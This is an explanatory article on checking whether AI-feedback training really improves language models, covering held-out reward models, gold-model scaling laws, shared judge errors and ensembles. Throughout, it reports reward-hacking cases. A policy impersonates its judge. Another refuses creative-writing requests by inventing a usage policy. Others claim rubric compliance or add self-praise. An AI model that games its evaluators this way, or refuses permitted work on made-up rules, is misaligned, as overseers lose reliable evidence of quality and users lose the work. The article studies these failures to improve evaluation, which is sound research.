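# Checking whether AI-feedback training really improves a language model: held-out reward models, other judges and further proxy measures

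## What has to be verified, and why is the training score not enough?

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) trains a language model on another model's judgements. It descends from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of responses and training makes the preferred kind more likely. Human comparisons are slow and expensive, so developers began using a model to make them. They then have to check whether the trained model has improved. Human evaluation is also slow and expensive, so developers usually use a model for this too, either to score the responses directly or to grade a benchmark.

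The intended quality is what the developers want from the responses, such as correct answers or sound medical advice. Every automatic score only approximates it. Training strongly optimizes the model for one of these scores, which causes most of the difficulty in checking whether the intended quality has improved.

### How AI-feedback training works

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the later training of a language model into fine-tuning on example answers, preference training, and reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can verify. AI feedback is mostly used in preference training, where it replaces human comparisons.

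Developers start with a set of prompts and a model that already follows instructions. The model in training, known as the policy, writes two or more responses to each prompt. A judge, usually a language model with written grading instructions, either picks the better response or scores each one. Many developers then fit a reward model, which gives any response a single number, to the judge's preferences. Others use the judge's scores directly, a variant that *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) introduced as direct RLAIF. In both cases, updates to the policy make high-scoring responses more likely. In the reinforcement-learning versions, the policy then writes new responses and the cycle repeats, often for hundreds of steps. The training judge is whichever model supplies the scores that these updates increase.

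The standard way to turn preferences into a reward is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952. For a prompt x and two responses A and B, it sets

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here r is the reward model's score. If two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% probability of being preferred. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring response's probability to 73%, and a lead of two points raises it to 88%. Fitting the reward model means choosing r to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible. The statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) points out that only differences between scores enter the formula, so adding the same constant to every score changes no probability. A reward of 4.2 is therefore meaningful only in comparison with other scores.

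The policy update then aims to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where π is the policy, π_ref is the policy as it stood before this training, and y is a response that π writes. The KL divergence measures, in nats, how far the policy's outputs have moved from their starting distribution, and β sets the price of each nat. The penalty is there because the reward model is imperfect. Without such a constraint, Srivastava and Aggarwal (2025), in *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models*, warn, the policy can decay into gibberish that happens to score well. Not everyone uses it. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, set β to zero because the penalty had brought them no better performance.

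Several procedures pursue this objective or a close relative of it:

- Proximal policy optimization (PPO) raises the probability of high-scoring responses in small steps, with a cap on how much any single update can gain from changing the policy.
- Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) samples a group of responses to one prompt and reinforces each according to how many standard deviations its score lies above the group's mean.
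- Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without a separate reward model and fits the policy to the preference pairs themselves.
- Best-of-n sampling changes no weights at all: the model writes n responses and the developer keeps the one with the highest score.

### Three claims about a gain

"The training worked" can mean that the training judge now gives the policy higher scores, that the policy also scores higher with judges or on benchmarks not used in training, or that the intended quality has improved. Developers care about the intended quality, but nobody can observe it directly for open-ended tasks, so a rise in one or two scores often serves as a proxy.

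*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) reports an experiment in which the training score and other judges' scores rose but the answers became no more correct. A small model, Qwen3-4B, answered grade-school mathematics problems, judged its own answers without seeing the correct ones, and then trained by DPO on pairs of accepted and rejected answers. Zhou kept the correct answers aside for auditing. On 1,319 test questions not used in training, the training judge's pass rate rose from 0.716 to 0.938, while accuracy went from 0.209 to 0.202. Judges from other model families also accepted more of the wrong answers after training. A Llama model's acceptance rate for wrong answers rose from 48% to 57%, and a Gemma model's rose from 76% to 92%.

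The size of that gap depends partly on the set-up. Zhou suppressed the model's reasoning to keep its accuracy low, which left many wrong answers for training to make persuasive. When the model could reason before answering, and started at 84% accuracy, the gap between pass rate and accuracy after training was under nine percentage points. The effect also appears without training. In a best-of-n test on programming problems, picking the candidate the judge rated highest out of 16 widened the gap between the judge's verdict and the true pass rate from 0.20 to 0.59, while the share of programs that worked rose only from 27% to 29%.

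### Why a rising score can leave quality behind

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write a judge's score as a sum:

score = true quality + bias + noise.

The bias term covers everything the judge rewards that the developers do not care about, such as length, flattery, a favoured layout or self-praise. Training raises the total score, but the update does not show which term increased. If the policy can find a rewarded mannerism more easily than it can improve the substance of its answers, the mannerism can account for most of the increase.

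Noise does less harm than bias because random errors tend to cancel over thousands of comparisons and give the policy nothing consistent to learn. An error that the judge repeats keeps rewarding the same behavior. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) describes human feedback as "high-noise, low-bias" and AI feedback as the reverse. This understates how many biases people share, but it explains why a judge's consistency is not reassuring here.

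The problem is an instance of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. A judge may rank ordinary responses quite well, but training moves the policy away from them and toward whatever scores highest, where responses the judge overrates are concentrated.

Reward hacking means raising the training score by exploiting its errors or omissions instead of improving. *RubricArmor* (2026) uses a strict definition, in which a rise in the imperfect score lowers the true objective. Wang, Hao and colleagues require only that the bias term grows while true quality stays flat or falls. Overoptimization means training past the point where quality stops rising with the score. Gao and colleagues worked out scaling laws for this turning point in 2023. Neither term quite covers a milder case, in which quality rises but the score rises by more, so the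 gain is real but overstated.

The training curves do not show when any of this begins. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) observes that the reward rises as intended and the KL divergence stays within its limit, so the decline stays hidden until someone runs a separate evaluation. KL divergence measures only how far the policy has moved, so a shift of five nats could be towards better answers or towards flattery.

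### New prompts and new judges

A developer who distrusts the training score can hold back prompts, a judge, or both. Held-out prompts, which are not used to train the policy, test for memorisation, meaning gains that exist only on the training questions. A held-out judge, or checking judge, is a model whose scores played no part in training. It tests whether the gain was specific to one scorer. Evaluations commonly use held-out prompts but include little information about the judge.

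In *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) trained several models on preferences from GPT-4 or Claude. They then measured each model's win rate (the share of prompts on which a judge prefers its response to a rival's) on 805 separate instructions. They used the same judge and grading prompt for training and evaluation so that a mismatch between the two would not affect their comparison of training methods. This design suited that comparison, but the win rate shows only how well a model satisfies GPT-4's preferences on new instructions, not whether those preferences are right.

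When a model supplies the reward, measuring that reward on new prompts may be a weak test of whether training has helped. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on competition-style mathematics, with a weaker Gemini as judge, and tracked reward and accuracy on problems outside the training half of their data. The reward kept rising while accuracy, after an early peak, fell. The gap between training and held-out reward was also much smaller in this run than in one that took its reward from an answer checker. Kenton and colleagues do not claim to know why, but one plausible reason is that persuading a judge carries over from problem to problem more easily than solving mathematics does. Their policy learned to insert commentary that impersonated the judge, and by 30% of the way through training it did so in about 90%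 of cases. An engineer who relied on a gap between training and held-out reward as a sign of trouble would have found the run with the judge reassuring.

Suppose a policy answers medical questions and a training judge scores the answers from 0 to 10. Suppose also that all the answers the policy can write to a given question are equally sound, so training cannot improve their actual quality, and that their substance earns 6 points on average. The judge, however, adds one point whenever an answer closes with a confident summary, such as "In short, this covers every likely cause and is fully accurate." The starting policy does this in 5% of its answers, so its average score is 6.05.

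Liu, Shi and Sun derive the best solution to the objective with the KL penalty. It multiplies the starting probability of each response by e^(r/β), then rescales the probabilities so that they sum to one. With β at 0.2, one extra point multiplies the odds of a confident summary by e^5, or about 148. The odds rise from 1:19 to nearly 8:1, so confident summaries make up 89% of answers. The average score rises from 6.05 to 6.89. This gain of 0.84 points exceeds the KL penalty, which is 0.46 points for a move of 2.3 nats.

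The habit of ending with a confident summary doesn't depend on the question. On a thousand medical questions that the policy has never seen, 89% of the answers again end this way, and the training judge's average score is again about 6.89. Testing on held-out prompts has correctly ruled out memorisation, but the answers are exactly as sound as before.

*OPD Before RL* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports a very similar case, in a training run where the reward came from a judge marking answers against a list of criteria. Asked to derive a formula in statistical physics, the policy stated that the derivation was complete, that the argument was factual and that the response met the criteria. It received full marks. A differently trained policy wrote out actual formulas for the same task and received 0.648. When the researchers told the same judge to give no credit for such statements and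 to quote supporting text, the average score over the run's late training responses dropped from 0.830 to 0.404, so about half of the reported score had depended on how the grading instructions treated these claims.

### How a check can fail

A checking judge helps only if its errors differ from the training judge's. In the medical example, if a new judge adds 0.6 points for a confident summary, its average score would rise from 6.03 to 6.53. This is a smaller gain than the training judge's, so a developer could easily conclude that the improvement is real but somewhat exaggerated. The true gain is zero, and the check has confirmed a false one because of a shared error, a mistake that both judges make on the same responses.

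Liu, Yu and colleagues found that policies trained with judges that reason before scoring did very well on new prompts, both with the stronger model used as the standard of truth and with a different judge on a public benchmark. One policy, built on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, won about 90% of creative-writing comparisons against Gemini 2.0 Flash by refusing the request, inventing a usage policy that the request supposedly broke, and adding an assessment that praised the refusal. Testing on new prompts with new judges did not catch this, though anyone reading the outputs would have seen that the writing had not improved.

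A check can also miss a real gain because it measures something else. A judge that marks only grammar would give the medical policy the same score after it had learned to ask about drug interactions. Wang, Hao and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on health questions with an ordinary judge. Its score rose from 42.8 to 47.4 on HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations, but only from 10.3 to 10.6 on Arena-Hard, a general benchmark in which a model compares responses. A developer who had only the Arena-Hard scores would have concluded that the training had changed almost nothing. HealthBench is also an approximation graded by a model, but it is aimed at what the training was meant to improve.

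Arena-Hard also failed to reveal harm. In another run, the researchers trained the model to follow instructions and added a bonus for self-praise to the reward. The model's score on a strict instruction-following test fell from 31.7 to 23.7, while its Arena-Hard score rose from 10.3 to 10.5. The researchers suspect that the model grading Arena-Hard also gives higher scores for self-praise.

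## What does a second reward model show about a training run?

An early way to check a training run was to score the policy with a second reward model not used in the training. Researchers developed the method for human feedback, and two designs from 2022 still shape how people use it. In one, developers split their preference data and train a reward model on each half. In the other, researchers use a large reward model in place of people and treat its scores as the truth.

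Both designs respond to a problem that researchers had already measured with human labels. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) describes policies that were trained to summarise Reddit posts using the same reward model, some lightly and some heavily. People then compared the policies' summaries with reference summaries. Light training made the summaries better. With heavier training, human preference fell below the reward model's prediction, and eventually the two moved in opposite directions. Measuring this was expensive because each policy needed new human comparisons.

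### Splitting the preference data

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, used a test that needed fewer resources. They had about 140,000 human comparisons of chatbot responses, some collected to teach helpfulness and others harmlessness. They split these in half and trained a reward model on each half. They then trained policies to raise the first model's score and used the second model only to measure those policies.

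Bai and colleagues made the two reward models' scores comparable by subtracting each model's average score on a separate set of several thousand samples. They ran the experiment with policies of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. In one version, every policy trained against a 52-billion-parameter reward model, and in the other, each trained against a reward model of its own size.

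The two scores agreed closely early in training. After about 150,000 training samples they diverged, with the training reward model giving the higher average. Larger reward models were more robust as training targets, and policies trained against small ones eventually scored poorly under the 52-billion-parameter model. Larger checking models also distinguished strong policies from weak ones more sharply, so a small one may show almost no difference where a larger one would show a clear gain.

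The gap between the two reward models' scores opens because each model learns some chance patterns from its own half of the data. Training against the first model exploits its patterns, but the second model learned from different comparisons and does not reward them. The gap therefore estimates how much of the gain depends on patterns specific to the first model.

The policy may still be improving when there is a gap between the two scores. If the training score rises by three points and the checking score by two, the policy may well have improved, but by less than the training score suggests. A checking score that levels off or falls while the training score keeps rising is much stronger evidence of overoptimization.

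Errors shared by both halves of the data do not show up in the gap between the two reward models' scores, which is why Bai and colleagues call their experiments inconclusive. Their crowdworkers, for example, did little fact-checking and often preferred responses with web links that did not work. Both halves presumably recorded this preference, so both reward models could have learned to reward invented links. A policy that invented more links would then have raised both scores.

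They also compared reward-model scores with crowdworkers' choices in a later run that used all of their data. The crowdworkers talked to versions of the policy from different points in training and picked the responses they preferred. The training reward model had predicted a considerably larger gain than these choices showed. Much of the difference arose because the reward model had scored single replies at the end of conversations that other models had written, while the crowdworkers held whole conversations with the policies under test. A shortfall against human judgement can therefore come partly from a change of inputs, so developers should have people and the reward model judge the same conversations before they attribute the shortfall to the reward model.

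*WebGPT* (2021), which describes a version of GPT-3 that answered questions using a web browser, gives a more direct test of a held-out reward model. The researchers trained a 175-billion-parameter "validation" reward model on a separate part of their data. It predicted human preferences well for best-of-n sampling, but the researchers do not claim the same for policies trained by reinforcement learning, where the check was most needed. One probable reason is that most of the comparisons came from imitation-trained models and best-of-n sampling, so the validation model had less training data from reinforcement learning and may have been less reliable there.

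Fresh comparisons can reduce this problem. Bai and colleagues had crowdworkers compare responses from new policies roughly every week and retrained their reward models on the results. Even so, their final reward model agreed with people on 74% of comparisons between responses from the earliest models and only 67% of those from the latest. Good responses are harder to tell apart, which limits how accurate any checking model can be as the policy improves.

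### A reward model in place of people

A split of the data shows when two reward models part ways, but not which of them is right. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, got around this by building an experiment in which the right answer was known. They took a reward model with 6 billion parameters, trained on human preferences for OpenAI's InstructGPT, and declared its scores to be the truth. A model in this role is called a gold model. The procedure then ran as follows:

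1. A policy wrote pairs of responses to a wide range of instructions.
2. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs, always preferring the response to which it gave the higher score.
3. Smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, trained on 90,000 of these labels. They are the proxies, since they approximate the gold model as an ordinary reward model approximates people.
4. The researchers optimized the policy against one proxy at a time, by reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling, and scored the results with the gold model.

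Gold scores require only computing time, so Gao and colleagues could measure them at many points. They shifted all scores so that the starting policy averaged zero, and expressed gold scores in standard deviations.

One of their test questions was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" When a small proxy chose the best of 10 answers, it picked "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. When it chose from 100 answers, it picked one about a tornado full of sharp debris. The proxy score rose to 0.90 and the gold score fell to −0.34. Scores on single questions vary erratically, but the average over many questions changes smoothly. As the proxy chooses from more answers, the average gold score rises, peaks and then falls, while the average proxy score keeps rising.

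### The scaling laws

Gao and colleagues describe the gold score as a function of d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The square root is a natural scale because KL divergence grows with the square of a small policy change, while reward grows in proportion to the change. Bai and colleagues had already found that reward rose roughly linearly with d for much of training.

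For best-of-n sampling, n alone determines the KL divergence. Rank all the responses the policy might write by proxy score, from u = 0 for the lowest to u = 1 for the highest. Ordinary sampling spreads u evenly. The best of n samples has density n·u^(n−1), because the other n − 1 samples must all rank below it. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this density under best-of-n sampling. The average of log u is −1/n, so

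KL = log n + (n − 1)(−1/n) = log n − (n − 1)/n.

The two laws for the gold score R are

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d).

The coefficients α and β come from fitting the curves and differ between the two methods. Roughly, α describes how quickly optimization improves the gold score, and β describes how quickly that benefit wears off.

The best-of-n curve peaks where its slope, α − 2βd, is zero. This gives d = α/(2β) and a gold score of α²/(4β). With α = 1 and β = 0.2, the peak is 1.25 at d = 2.5, or 6.25 nats, which corresponds to about 1,400 samples per prompt:

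| Samples per prompt (n) | KL divergence (nats) | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,407 | 6.25 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

Sixteen samples bring 79% of the largest possible gain. The decline after the peak is slow, so in this example a developer using best-of-n sampling with a few hundred samples would not see it.

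For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β − β log d. It reaches zero at d = e^(α/β − 1), where the gold score is β times d. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, the score peaks at 1.36 when d = 2.72, a KL divergence of 7.4 nats. The gain disappears by d = 7.39, or 55 nats. The formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so Gao and colleagues do not expect it to hold at the very start of training.

They chose the form of the best-of-n law using data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), then tested it on larger n. It predicted the gold scores well up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats). They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy scores, which are the scores a developer sees during training.

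Reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling to reach the same gold score, so a KL limit that suits one method does not suit the other. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold scores against proxy scores, the two methods looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak. A developer with a checking model can therefore compare methods better by plotting the checking score against the training score than by plotting it against KL divergence.

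### What moved the peak

Larger proxies gave higher peaks. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could keep α the same for all proxy sizes and explain the improvement by a steady fall in β. Small changes in β move the peak a long way because its position depends on β exponentially. If β drops from 0.5 to 0.4 in the example above, the peak moves from 7.4 to 20 nats and rises from 1.36 to 1.79.

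More preference data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Repeating the same data was no substitute for collecting more. Four passes over 2,000 comparisons left the validation loss at 0.684, close to the 0.693 of random guessing, whereas 8,000 different comparisons lowered it to 0.655.

Policy size had little effect on over-optimization. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than a 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started from a higher level, but their gold scores peaked at nearly the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same. Gao and colleagues tried only these two sizes, so this is weak evidence about much larger policies.

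In their experiments, runs with a KL penalty had higher proxy scores at a given KL divergence, but no better gold scores. The penalty only kept the policy from moving further, much as ending the run early would have done. They warn that this result may depend on the training settings. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023), a large enough penalty did prevent the decline in a run with a single reward model, but it considerably reduced the final gold score.

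The laws also suggest why collecting new labels during training helps. Suppose developers cover the distance d in k equal stages and train a new reward model before each one. If α and β stay constant and the distances add up, the final gold score is βd log k higher than with a single stage. In the example with β = 0.5 and d = 2.72, using two stages would add 0.94 to a score of 1.36. Gao and colleagues derived this result from their formula but did not test it, and it cannot hold as stages become arbitrarily short.

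### Why random errors alone do not lower quality

Part of the gap between proxy and gold scores comes from a purely statistical effect, regressional Goodhart. Suppose that a response has gold score X and that the proxy gives it X + Z, where Z is an error unrelated to X. A response with a very high proxy score is probably good, but it has probably also benefited from a lucky error. If X and Z follow normal distributions, the expected gold score of a response with proxy score s is

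E[X | X + Z = s] = E[X] + (s − E[X] − E[Z]) · Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)).

If X and Z both average zero and have variances of 1 and 0.5, the fraction is two thirds. Responses with a proxy score of 3 then have an average gold score of 2, and those with a proxy score of 6 average 4. A third of the apparent gain is false, but responses with higher proxy scores are still better on average.

This holds for any variances, because the fraction is positive whenever gold scores vary. Regressional Goodhart can make a gain look too large, but on these assumptions it cannot make the gold score fall. The falling curves must have another cause, either errors with a different distribution or errors that grow as the policy changes.

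Gao and colleagues think the second explanation accounts for most of the decline. In a reward model's training data, longer answers may have been better, so the model learned to reward length. Optimization then produces answers longer than any in that data, where extra length no longer helps. This kind of failure, outside the range of the proxy's training data, is called extremal Goodhart. In an example from Coste and colleagues, a policy trained against a single reward model was asked for the airport closest to Seattle. It named the right one, then repeated over many sentences that the airport was a major hub.

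A second reward model handles the regressional part very well. If its errors average zero and are unrelated to both X and Z, the selected responses with a proxy score of 3 will average 2 on the second model, which is their true average. Each reward model makes the same error every time it scores a given response. Extremal failures are harder to catch because two reward models trained on similar responses may both misjudge the responses the policy produces outside that range.

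### What later work keeps and changes

The rise and fall has also appeared outside the original experiments. Coste and colleagues reproduced it with openly available models, using a 1.4-billion-parameter policy and a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports a similar decline for DPO, and *Rubric Dropout* (2026) found a similar decline with rubric rewards.

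Coste and colleagues also made a quarter of the gold model's labels wrong in many of their runs, because human annotators often disagree. Without this noise, they found the decline hard to observe in best-of-n sampling, even with up to 12,500 samples per prompt.

A good score on ordinary held-out comparisons does not guarantee that a reward model will resist overoptimization during training. Coste and colleagues trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds. The one with the highest validation loss did not overoptimize, while others with lower losses did. This result casts doubt on the idea, for which Gao and colleagues had weak evidence, that reward models with equal validation loss resist optimization equally well.

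The main revision concerns the amount of preference data, for which Gao and colleagues had found no clean law. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one from a simple model in which a policy must choose a good response using only M recorded comparisons. Gold scores in this model follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The gain over the starting policy can be no larger than

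σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where K is the permitted KL divergence and p is the share of all responses that are suitable for a given prompt.

The bound combines two limits. First, a policy that may move only K nats can gain at most σ√(2K), because it cannot concentrate enough on the best responses to gain more. Second, the data limit the gain, because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses and give no information about the rest. Aouad and colleagues also construct cases that come within a constant factor of the bound. They conclude that the KL budget should grow roughly as log(pM), so each doubling of the data justifies only about 0.7 more nats.

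The experiments used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. The proxies were trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The experiments recorded the highest gold score each proxy could achieve on 128 new prompts, with 8,192 responses to choose from per prompt. For the smallest proxy with clean labels, a curve in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for a curve in √M and 57.1% for a straight line in M.

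The slow growth is well supported, but the exact formula is less certain. For the smallest proxy, plain log M fitted almost as well as the square root, at 99.0%, and with noisy labels it fitted slightly better. The evidence for the square root is clearer with the two larger proxies and clean labels. The abstract's fits of 97% to 99% apply only to clean labels. When a third of the labels differed from the clean ones, the fits were around 95% to 96%.

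This revision keeps the early part of the older law, in which the gain grows with √KL, and adds a limit set by the data. The older law is still needed to describe the decline, because the new bound levels off and never falls. The bound can therefore suggest where further optimization stops being useful, but not how much damage it would do. Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted responses from a fixed model instead of training policies, and they leave tests with policy training and human preferences to future work.

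If their law carries over to training, splitting the data for a check would do little harm. Holding back half of 140,000 comparisons for a checking model would lower √(log M) by 3%. The loss in the bound would be somewhat greater if p is small, but still modest for a developer who would otherwise have no second score.

### A held-out reward model is not a gold model

Gao and colleagues defined quality as the gold model's score, so the gold model cannot be wrong in their experiment. In practice, a held-out reward model is just another approximation of quality, trained on limited data like the first reward model.

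When the proxy chose from 30,000 answers to the riddle, it picked one that described a pothole as a structural vulnerability that lets water in and damages passing vehicles. The gold model gave this answer 0.55, more than the 0.48 it had given to "A sponge". The pothole answer is therefore better by the experiment's standard, though most people who know the riddle would disagree. A stronger language model used as the standard of truth, as it was by Liu, Yu and colleagues, could differ from human judgment in the same way.

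Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their design leaves out the mismatch between labels and what people want. They also note that their results may not transfer to real settings, because reward models' errors can be substantially correlated. Their policies were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and they expect the laws may not hold for policies that can. Kenton and colleagues trained a policy that learned to impersonate its judge, which suggests that this is no longer a remote concern.

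A held-out reward model can mislead a developer about when to stop even if its errors are only moderately similar to those of the training reward model. Suppose that true quality follows the reinforcement-learning law with α = 1 and β = 0.5, so that it peaks at 1.36 after 7.4 nats, and that the held-out model's score follows the same law with β = 0.4. The held-out score is 1.63 when true quality peaks, and it keeps rising to a peak of 1.79 at 20 nats. If the developer stopped there, true quality would have fallen to 1.12.

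## How much is a check worth when two models share errors?

A checking model's score leaves out some of the false gain in a training score and keeps the rest. How much it keeps depends on the errors that the two models share. Suppose that every response has an intended quality q and that two models score it as follows:

training score = q + s + t

checking score = q + s + e

Here s is the shared error, t is an error only the training model makes, and e is an error only the checking model makes. We assume all four quantities are independent and normally distributed.

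If training favours responses with high training scores, each part of that score rises in proportion to its variance. When the average training score rises by G,

rise in quality = G · Var(q) / (Var(q) + Var(s) + Var(t))

rise in checking score = G · (Var(q) + Var(s)) / (Var(q) + Var(s) + Var(t)).

Let the variances of q, s and t be 1, 0.5 and 0.5. A training gain of 2 then consists of 1 point of quality, 0.5 of shared error and 0.5 of private error. The checking score rises by 1.5, and a third of that rise is shared error. The checking model's private error e does not change the average checking score, because training does not select for it.

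The 0.5-point gap between the two gains measures only the training model's private error. If s had a variance of 1 and t had a variance of 0, both scores would rise by 2, but quality would still rise by only 1.

A developer can't tell from the two scores how much of the confirmed gain is real. Both scores depend only on the sum of q and s, so they would be the same if q had a variance of 1.5 and s had none, or the other way round. The true gain would be 1.5 in the first case and zero in the second. More test prompts would not help because, as *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) points out, they reduce sampling noise but leave a judge's systematic distortion in place. They would only make the estimate of 1.5 more precise.

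Labels from another source could separate q from s, provided their errors are unrelated to the models' errors. *A Closed-Form Estimator and Diagnostic Battery for Anchor-Judge Error Correlation* (2026) warns that if the builders of such a reference set share the judges' biases, the estimate of shared error is wrong and nothing reveals it.

### From selection to training

The same proportions hold for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, prove a general formula for a policy that perfectly optimizes a reward r with penalty β. Its gain on any other score r′ is

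Cov(r′, e^(r/β)) / E[e^(r/β)],

where the covariance and the average are over the starting policy's responses. If the scores follow normal distributions, this simplifies to Cov(r′, r)/β. With the variances above and β = 1, the training score rises by 2, quality by 1 and the checking score by 1.5, at a cost of 1 nat. Halving β doubles all three gains and raises the cost to 4 nats, but a third of the confirmed gain is still false.

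The formula also lets a developer predict a gain before training, by scoring samples from the starting policy with both models. Monteiro Paes and colleagues typically needed fewer than a thousand samples per prompt for a stable estimate, though more when the penalty was small. The prediction is an upper limit for the training score. In their tests on summarisation and safety, best-of-n sampling came close to this limit, while PPO, GRPO and DPO stayed well below it.

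### What the derivation leaves out

Quality cannot fall in this model, because the shared error is unrelated to quality. In practice, though, judges may overrate bad responses in particular. Suppose that q, s and t have variances of 1, 2 and 0.4, and that q and s have a covariance of −1.2. If the training score rises by 2, the checking score then rises by 1.2 even though quality falls by 0.4.

The derivation also leaves out extremal Goodhart, because it takes its variances from the starting policy's responses. It assumes, too, that one shared error accounts for everything the models get wrong together. Every real judge panel in *A Closed-Form Estimator and Diagnostic Battery for Anchor-Judge Error Correlation* failed a preliminary test of a similar assumption. The derivation is therefore more useful for showing how a check goes wrong than for estimating the size of the error in a particular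 run.

### Reward models that differ only in their random seeds

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, measured how much of the error in reward models is specific to each model and how much is shared. They pretrained the T5 language model five times at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. The five runs differed only in their random seed, which set the initial weights and the sample of pretraining text. They then fine-tuned each pretrained model five times per task with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models for each task and size.

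The three tasks were summarising Reddit posts, answering as a helpful assistant, and writing news summaries consistent with the article. The 25 models performed almost identically on held-out data similar to their training data. The 3-billion-parameter models, for example, averaged 71.4% accuracy on Reddit summaries, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points.

The reward models differed much more once a policy was optimized against one of them. When a 3-billion-parameter reward model chose the best of 64 Reddit summaries, it scored its choices an average of 2.21 points higher than a single random sample. Reward models from the same pretraining run scored them 1.96 points higher, and those from other pretraining runs 1.68 points higher. A check with a model from the same run would have confirmed 89% of the gain, and one from another run 76%. The difference comes from errors shared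 by models from the same pretraining run, and it did not disappear in larger models.

Choosing among 16 summaries, two 3-billion-parameter reward models picked the same one 57% of the time if they shared a pretraining run and 40% if they did not. During reinforcement learning, their rankings of the policy's outputs diverged further, especially when the KL penalty was weak.

In the split-data test of Bai and colleagues, the two reward models were built from base models with the same pretraining data. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore suspect that the gap between the two models' scores understated the overoptimization.

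The choice of base model can matter in the same way. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026), Christian, Thompson and colleagues trained reward models from Llama and Gemma on identical preference data with identical settings. When the models scored one-word answers to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is, the Llama versions ranked words about achievement and freedom higher, and the Gemma versions ranked words about love and relationships higher. Mitigating the difference took roughly 100,000 preference pairs. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that reward models also score text from their own base model slightly higher, whatever preference data they learned from. A checking model with a different base therefore has a better chance of exposing such biases.

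### Five reward models instead of one

If different pretraining runs produce different errors, training on the average of several reward models should cancel some of those errors. Eisenstein and colleagues tested ensembles of five reward models, built either from five pretraining seeds or from one pretrained model fine-tuned with five seeds. They scored the resulting policies with a larger T5-XXL reward model trained on the same preference data.

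The table gives the T5-XXL score on the assistant task for policies trained against the smallest reward models. Each ensemble used its members' mean score.

| KL penalty | Single reward model | Five fine-tuning seeds | Five pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |

The choice of reward model hardly mattered when the penalty was fairly strong. With the weakest penalty, the single reward model led to a collapse, five fine-tuning seeds barely prevented it, and five pretraining seeds kept most of the gain. More cautious ways of combining the scores, such as subtracting the standard deviation from the mean, made little difference.

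The researchers worried that T5-XXL might share errors with the reward models used in training, since it was trained on the same preference data. They also used PaLM 2, which was not trained on that data, to compare the policies' responses with those of the starting policy. Because PaLM 2 was expensive to run, they used it only for the 3-billion-parameter reward models. Like T5-XXL, it favoured the ensembles, but it revealed more reward hacking. Its win rates fell as policies moved further from their starting point, while the T5-XXL scores for the same reward models had mostly kept rising. PaLM 2 could also be wrong, but this disagreement is what one would expect if shared preference data had made the T5-XXL check too generous.

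### Hacks that every reward model rewarded

Eisenstein and colleagues then read the outputs and found five habits that the ensembles had not prevented:

- About half of the assistant's answers became lists, compared with roughly 8% of both preferred and rejected answers in the preference data.
- Reddit summaries doubled in length.
- The longest stretch of text that they shared with the original post also doubled.
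- News summaries trained for factual consistency became much shorter.
- These news summaries also left out numbers, which made them less specific and harder to fault.

Policies trained against individual members of the ensemble developed much the same habits. The preference data gave at most weak support for some of these habits. For example, preferred Reddit summaries were only slightly longer than rejected ones, but the trained policies wrote summaries far longer than any in the data.

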